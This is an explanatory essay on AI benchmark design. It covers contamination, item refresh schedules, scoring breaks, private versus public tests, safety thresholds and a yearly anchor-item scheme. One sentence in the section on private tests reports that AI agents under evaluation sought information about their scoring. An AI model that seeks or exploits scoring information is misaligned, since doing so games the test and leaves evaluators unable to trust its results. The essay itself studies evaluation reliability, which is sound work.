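Models can also take a test long after its round. The 5 March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 was tested on SWE-rebench's problems from February. It had probably not trained on them, since training ends some time before release, but this is less certain for each later model. *MathArena* (2025), the paper behind a mathematics test, puts a warning sign on the score of any model released after the competition it was tested on, and SWE-rebench marks such scores in red.

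### Six designs

Six projects deal with these problems in different ways:

- White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, introduced a general test of about 1,000 questions on mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions.
- Liang, Yu and colleagues, in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, describe ArxivRoll, which turns passages from new research papers into puzzles.
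- SWE-rebench gives models real problems from public software projects. Its maintainers run every model themselves with the same instructions.
- MathArena, which *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes in its current form, takes problems from new mathematics competitions and research papers.
- ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles. It consists of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to work out.
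- Scale AI, a company that sells training data and tests models, ranks models on private questions in its SEAL leaderboards.

| Test | How often items change | Secrecy | Old items | Old scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | About a sixth per update, all of them in about six months | Newest questions secret for a month | Published | Maintainers rerun 40 to 50 models and drop the rest |
| ArxivRoll | All of them every six months | Secret until testing ends | Published and marked as expired | Only ranks carry over, among the same models |
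| SWE-rebench | Monthly at first, in larger batches since spring 2026 | None, since the problems come from public projects | Published | Retired models get no new scores |
| MathArena | With each competition, and monthly for research papers | None after a competition | Published, except answers to one contest | A statistical model fills in missing scores |
| ARC Prize | Harder grid puzzles in 2025, and a new kind of task in 2026 | Hidden set for official scores | Hidden set stays hidden | Separate scores for each version |
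| SEAL | Irregularly | Private | Stay private | Separate leaderboard for each test |

Frequent changes to the items take continuous work, and maintainers can fall behind. According to systems-analysis.ru, as of July 2026 the latest public release of LiveCodeBench still ended with problems from April 2025.

### LiveBench and the questions that stay

White and colleagues reported that the order of the models hardly changed across LiveBench's first two updates, with a rank correlation above 0.997 each time. The average score of the models present throughout fell by about 1.2%. These models were in effect anchor systems, so the fall measures how much harder the test became.

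Both results depend heavily on the questions that stayed. The first update added 90 questions to the original 910, and the second replaced 132 of the 1,000. Each updated version shared about nine tenths of its questions with the one before, so stable rankings are not surprising. If the fall was 1.2 percentage points and came entirely from the 222 new questions, those questions were roughly 5 points harder than the rest, and a complete refresh of the same kind would lower an unchanged model's score by about 5 points.

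LiveBench's maintainers deliberately make the test harder over time, choosing what to replace mainly by its age and how easily current models solve it. This keeps LiveBench useful for ranking new models but makes its headline scores a poor record of progress.

Epoch AI notes that each LiveBench release fixes its tasks and scoring, so people can compare models within a release. They also need to use the same software. On the August 2024 release, GPT-4o mini scored 41% with the version of *LiveBench* in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of AI tests, and 44% in the original project's records. Its mathematics scores were 17.9% and 39.3%, respectively. Inspect Evals' maintainers checked the mathematics scoring, found no obvious fault, and noted that there were only 232 questions. But chance is unlikely to explain a 21-point gap on the same release, so the two programs probably differ in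 how they pose the questions or read the answers.

### When the problems and the rules change together

SWE-rebench's update for February 2026 shows how much the scores of unchanged models can move. Two models from the Chinese company Moonshot appear in both the January and the February results:

| Model | January problems | February problems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |
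| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |

The maintainers had changed the rules as well as the problems. They removed a worked example from the instructions, lifted a limit of 80 steps per problem, and began to tell models the names of functions that some of the hidden checks use. The new problems may also have been easier. Nobody can separate these causes using only the published scores, but the maintainers could by running both models on the January problems under the new rules.

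The step limit alone probably does not explain the rise. In an earlier check, doubling it to 160 steps raised the score of one version of GPT-5 only from 36.3% to 38.3%, although the limit may have lowered other models' scores more. The two Kimi models also swapped places in the ranking, so no single correction would make January's scores comparable with February's.

The February round had only 57 problems, so the choice of problems gives a score near 60% a standard error of about 6.5 points. The leaderboard gives much smaller margins, such as 0.66 points for Claude Opus 4.6, which came first with 65.3%. Margins this small can only cover variation between repeated runs on the same problems, so they don't show how much a score might change with next month's problems.

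AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that the maintainers moved to larger batches in May 2026, with 110 new tasks covering March to May. That cuts the standard error to about 4.7 points. Coverage of older models is still weak, because 63 of the 97 entries had no score for February. Outsiders can fill some of these gaps, since Andriushchenko (2026), in *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, published 860 of the past tasks in June.

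A fixed test avoids these breaks only until models master it. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 similar coding problems. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 led with 97% on 1 September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. The difference between 97% and February's best score of 65.3% on SWE-rebench is not evidence of contamination, because the models, dates and problems all differ.

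### Using a set once

ArxivRoll comes closest to a test that is secret, new and used once. A program turns passages from recent papers into three kinds of puzzle. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps with the right sentences, or choose the passage that comes next.

To see how much the result depends on chance in making the puzzles, Liang and colleagues generated 32 sets from the same papers and gave them all to a small model, Llama 3 8B. The standard deviation of its scores was below one point. But the next round will use different papers, and this check cannot show whether they will produce harder puzzles.

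The project also calculates a "rugged score", which is meant to show how far public tests flatter a model. For a public and a private test in the same field, it is:

rugged score = 2 × (public − private) ÷ (public + private)

A model that scores 80% on the public test and 40% on the private one gets 0.67. The full score averages such results over several fields. Liang and colleagues explain that only a version based on ranks is comparable between rounds, and only for the same group of models. Ranks cannot show whether the whole group has improved.

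The rugged score also counts any gap as overestimation, whatever the cause. Phi-4-Reasoning put the sentences in the right order only about 2% of the time, while guessing among four choices, as in the published example, would give about 25%. The researchers cut off each answer after 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a model that reasons before it answers may never have reached its choice. That would raise its rugged score even if it had never seen a public test.

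### New competitions and new kinds of task

MathArena has had to change its material quickly. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the average score across its tests was 84% in May 2026, up from 45% a year earlier. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and 74% on research-level questions. The maintainers now update only one of the tests in the original MathArena paper, Project Euler, a series of problems that combine mathematics and programming.

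Because running every model on every test would cost too much, the maintainers stop testing older models and estimate the missing scores with item response theory, following the Epoch Capabilities Index. Comparisons of this year's overall averages with last year's therefore rely partly on predicted scores for tests that the models never took. These predictions have the same weaknesses as other latent scales, especially when few models have taken both the old and the new tests.

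Competitions that require full proofs have very few problems. The Olympiad has six, and the largest of the other proof sets has 12. The maintainers use these problems to follow the field as a whole and warn against using them to compare individual models. They have more research questions, 103 in one set, because a language model drafts the questions from new papers and a person then reviews them.

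ARC Prize changed the kind of task as well as the items in ARC-AGI-3. When the new test opened on 25 March 2026, ARC Prize reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. A much lower score on this test than on the older puzzles would not mean that a model had become worse.

Human testing provides a rough check on difficulty across these versions. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, at least two members of the public had solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, out of the two to ten who tried it. This shows that the tasks are solvable, but not how hard they are for a machine.

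Familiarity with these games can raise scores a lot. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one known game with software built specially for it. The official leaderboard does not allow such software and gives every model the same instructions.

### Private questions and public methods

Developers can learn from any question they have seen, which suggests hiding all of them. Truong and colleagues argue for hiding a test's *content* (the questions and answers) but publishing its *design* (what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so). Their example is the SAT, whose makers keep the questions confidential but publish specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades.

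They are less clear about scoring rules, which they class as content but also list among the things to publish. Publishing the rules is better for comparing rounds, because if organisers secretly made the marking more lenient, readers would mistake the change for progress.

Their closest example from AI is NIST's series of face recognition tests. These compare programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person, and programs that search for a face in a large collection. Any company can submit a program, and NIST tests every program under the same conditions on images that the companies never see. It often keeps the images secret even after the evaluation. It publishes its procedures, the rates of false matches and missed matches, and analyses of errors for different groups of people.

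NIST can do this because it runs the programs on its own computers. Testing a hosted language model means sending the questions to the company that hosts it. An organiser could use NIST's method for open-weight models. For other models, it would need a copy from the developer, or at least an enforceable promise not to keep the questions.

The organisers of a 2026 event at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, made a stronger case for private tests, arguing that contamination becomes "impossible by design" if a model has never seen the benchmark. That is true the first time a model is tested, but testing a hosted model can expose the questions to the developer's next model. Test organisers also need to keep scoring information from the models, since METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents under evaluation in July had sought information about their scoring.

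When test questions are hidden, outsiders cannot show that the answer key has mistakes or that half of a "reasoning" test really tests factual recall. Supporters of full openness therefore prefer to publish everything and deal with contamination by adding new items. Others would accept full secrecy because they think an uncontaminated score matters more than a reproducible one.

The owner of a private test may also have an interest in the result. Scale AI has experts write and review SEAL's questions, and excludes models that may have seen them. But it also supplies training data to developers. Truong and colleagues warn that this data may resemble the test, which would help the models of Scale AI's customers even if no question leaked. This could happen unintentionally, for instance if the same experts wrote both.

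Scale AI was still adding tests in the summer of 2026. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists a new SEAL test in June on reorganising existing code, on which Claude Fable 5 led 14 models with a score of 54.76. Some of the company's test material is public, including 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, its harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

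When organisers refresh a secret test, they can publish the old questions, which answers much of the objection that outsiders cannot check it. Outsiders can then look for wrong answers, rerun models and judge whether the questions measured what the organisers said they did. But they have to wait until the questions are published, and a conflict of interest can still affect the next set. An independent auditor who sees the current questions would help with both problems.

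### What new items cost

The cost of a test question depends mostly on whether an expert has to write it. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes for questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500. The final test has 2,500 questions, so the prizes average $200 per question, although most questions earned nothing. That figure excludes the organisers' work and much of the reviewers' work. It is far below the roughly $13,000 per target that NIH paid to run CASP's 2024 round.

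Test items take less work to produce when a program can generate them from existing material. White and colleagues make one kind of LiveBench question by adding spelling mistakes to the summaries of new papers. The model has to correct the mistakes, and the original text is the answer key. These questions are easy to replace, but they all test much the same skill, and developers can train for the format.

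Running the models is often cheap by comparison. In February 2026, SWE-rebench reported an average cost of $1.12 per problem for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.19 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. One pass of Claude Opus 4.6 through all 57 problems therefore costs about $64. But *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that some systems that write computer-checked proofs cost more than $50 per problem, and people still have to grade ordinary proofs.

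### Safety thresholds

Some tests are used to decide whether a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Replacing every item in such a test does little harm to a ranking of models, but it can make a safety threshold unreliable, because the threshold is meant to mark a fixed level of ability.

Suppose a developer has promised extra security for any model that can solve half of a set of hacking tasks. A new version of the test might be 8 points easier or 8 points harder:

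| Score on the original tasks | Change in the new tasks | Score on the new tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 8 points easier | 53% | False alarm |
| 55% | 8 points harder | 47% | Missed warning |

Routinely dropping easy tasks is especially risky in tests of frontier models, because the best score may stay at 40% for years while the models improve past the level that the threshold was meant to detect.

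METR's change of version in January 2026 is an example of such a break. METR's time horizons matter for safety because a model that can work for a long time without help could also do harm without help. If a developer had set a threshold of 100 minutes on the old version, Claude Opus 4 (86 minutes) and o3 (94 minutes) would have been below it. On the new version they scored 101 and 121 minutes, so both would have crossed the threshold although neither model had changed.

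METR marked the break by giving the new version its own number, and it published old and new results together for the models tested on both. A developer with a threshold set on the old version could use these results to convert it, but only roughly. Based on the four models closest to 100 minutes, a threshold of 100 minutes on the old version could correspond to anywhere between about 107 and 155 minutes on the new one.

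A developer can allow for this uncertainty by acting before a model's score reaches the threshold. Suppose a score has a standard error of 5 points, as it would with 100 tasks, and the link to the original test adds an error of 4 points. The combined standard error is √(5² + 4²), or 6.4 points. To miss no more than 5% of models that are exactly at the 50% threshold, the developer has to act when a score reaches about 39.5%. However, the developer would then also act half the time on a model whose true level is only 39.5%.

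Keeping the original tasks secret and running them alongside the new ones is safer, as long as the old tasks still work. If a leak raises scores on the old tasks, it will probably cause a false alarm, which is usually the less harmful mistake. The developer should not drop the old tasks merely because models have begun to solve them, since that may be the change the test was meant to detect.

### A yearly cycle

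The methods from the older contests can work together in a test of frontier models that changes every year. In this example, each round has 400 new items for the ranking and two batches of 100 secret anchor items:

| Year | Items for the ranking | Anchors also used the year before | Anchors also used the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 new | – | Batch A |
| 2 | 400 new | Batch A | Batch B |
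| 3 | 400 new | Batch B | Batch C |

The cycle works as follows:

1. The organisers write 400 ranking items and one batch of anchors. They publish the scoring rules and the mix of topics, but not the items.
2. During one month, they test the models that are available. The anchors do not count towards the ranking.
3. They run five archived open-weight models on all the items. They keep these models' files and the software around them unchanged.
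4. For the rest of the year, they test later models on the 400 ranking items, but mark those scores as late and never send these models the anchors.
5. When the next round opens, they publish the old ranking items. They publish each batch of anchors after its second use.

Each part deals with a different failure and has its own cost:

| Part | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New ranking items | Memorised answers and tuning on old items | Writing and checking 400 items a year |
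| Secret anchors | Unknown change in difficulty for current models | Another 100 items a year, and the risk of leaks |
| Overlapping batches | Growing exposure of the anchors | Errors add up over several years |
| Archived models | Leaked anchors, and changes in rules or software | Storage, upkeep and running costs |
| One testing month | Models that arrive after the items have spread | Some models wait almost a year for an official score |
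| Publishing retired items | Mistakes that outsiders cannot see | Nobody can use the items as a secret test again |

Suppose the best model scores 60% on the ranking items in the first year, and another model scores 62% on new ranking items in the second. On batch A, the two models score 58% and 66%, which suggests a gain of 8 points. The archived models average 45% on the first year's ranking items and 40% on the second year's, so the new items are about 5 points harder. Adjusting for this difference raises the estimated gain on the ranking items from 2 points to 7.

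The anchor estimate has a standard error of about 4 points. For the other estimate, suppose an archived model and a leading model disagree on 30% of the items. The gap between their scores then has a standard error of 2.7 points in each year, and the change in that gap has a standard error of 3.9 points. Averaging the two estimates gives a gain of 7.5 points with a standard error of about 2.8. The 95% range runs from about 2 to 13 points, so the organisers can say that the best model improved, but not precisely by how much.

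Comparing the two estimates also helps reveal leaks. If the anchors had shown a gain of 20 points while the archived models still implied 7, the 13-point difference would be 2.3 times its standard error. The organisers should then suspect that batch A had leaked and report the lower estimate with a warning. A leak that added only 5 points would usually go unnoticed. For a 5-point difference to be twice its standard error, they would need about five times as many items of both kinds.

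The 500 new items would cost $100,000 a year at $200 each, or $250,000 at $500, not counting staff and reviewers. If each item cost as much to run as a problem on SWE-rebench, running a model like Claude Opus 4.6 once on all 600 items would cost about $670. Running five archived models would cost about $600 to $2,300 in total. Keeping old models in the test is therefore much cheaper than writing the questions, and current projects could adopt it more easily than any other part of the design.

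As frontier models improve, the organisers need to add a stronger open-weight model every year or two and run it alongside the old ones before retiring any. They can also run it on earlier test items, provided its training ended before those items became public.

For tests of dangerous abilities, the plan needs to change so that independent auditors check retired questions in private, because publishing questions about weapons or hacking could help people do harm. Truong and colleagues describe a similar exception in HELM, an otherwise open test from Stanford University. Its medical version withholds some items to protect patients' privacy.
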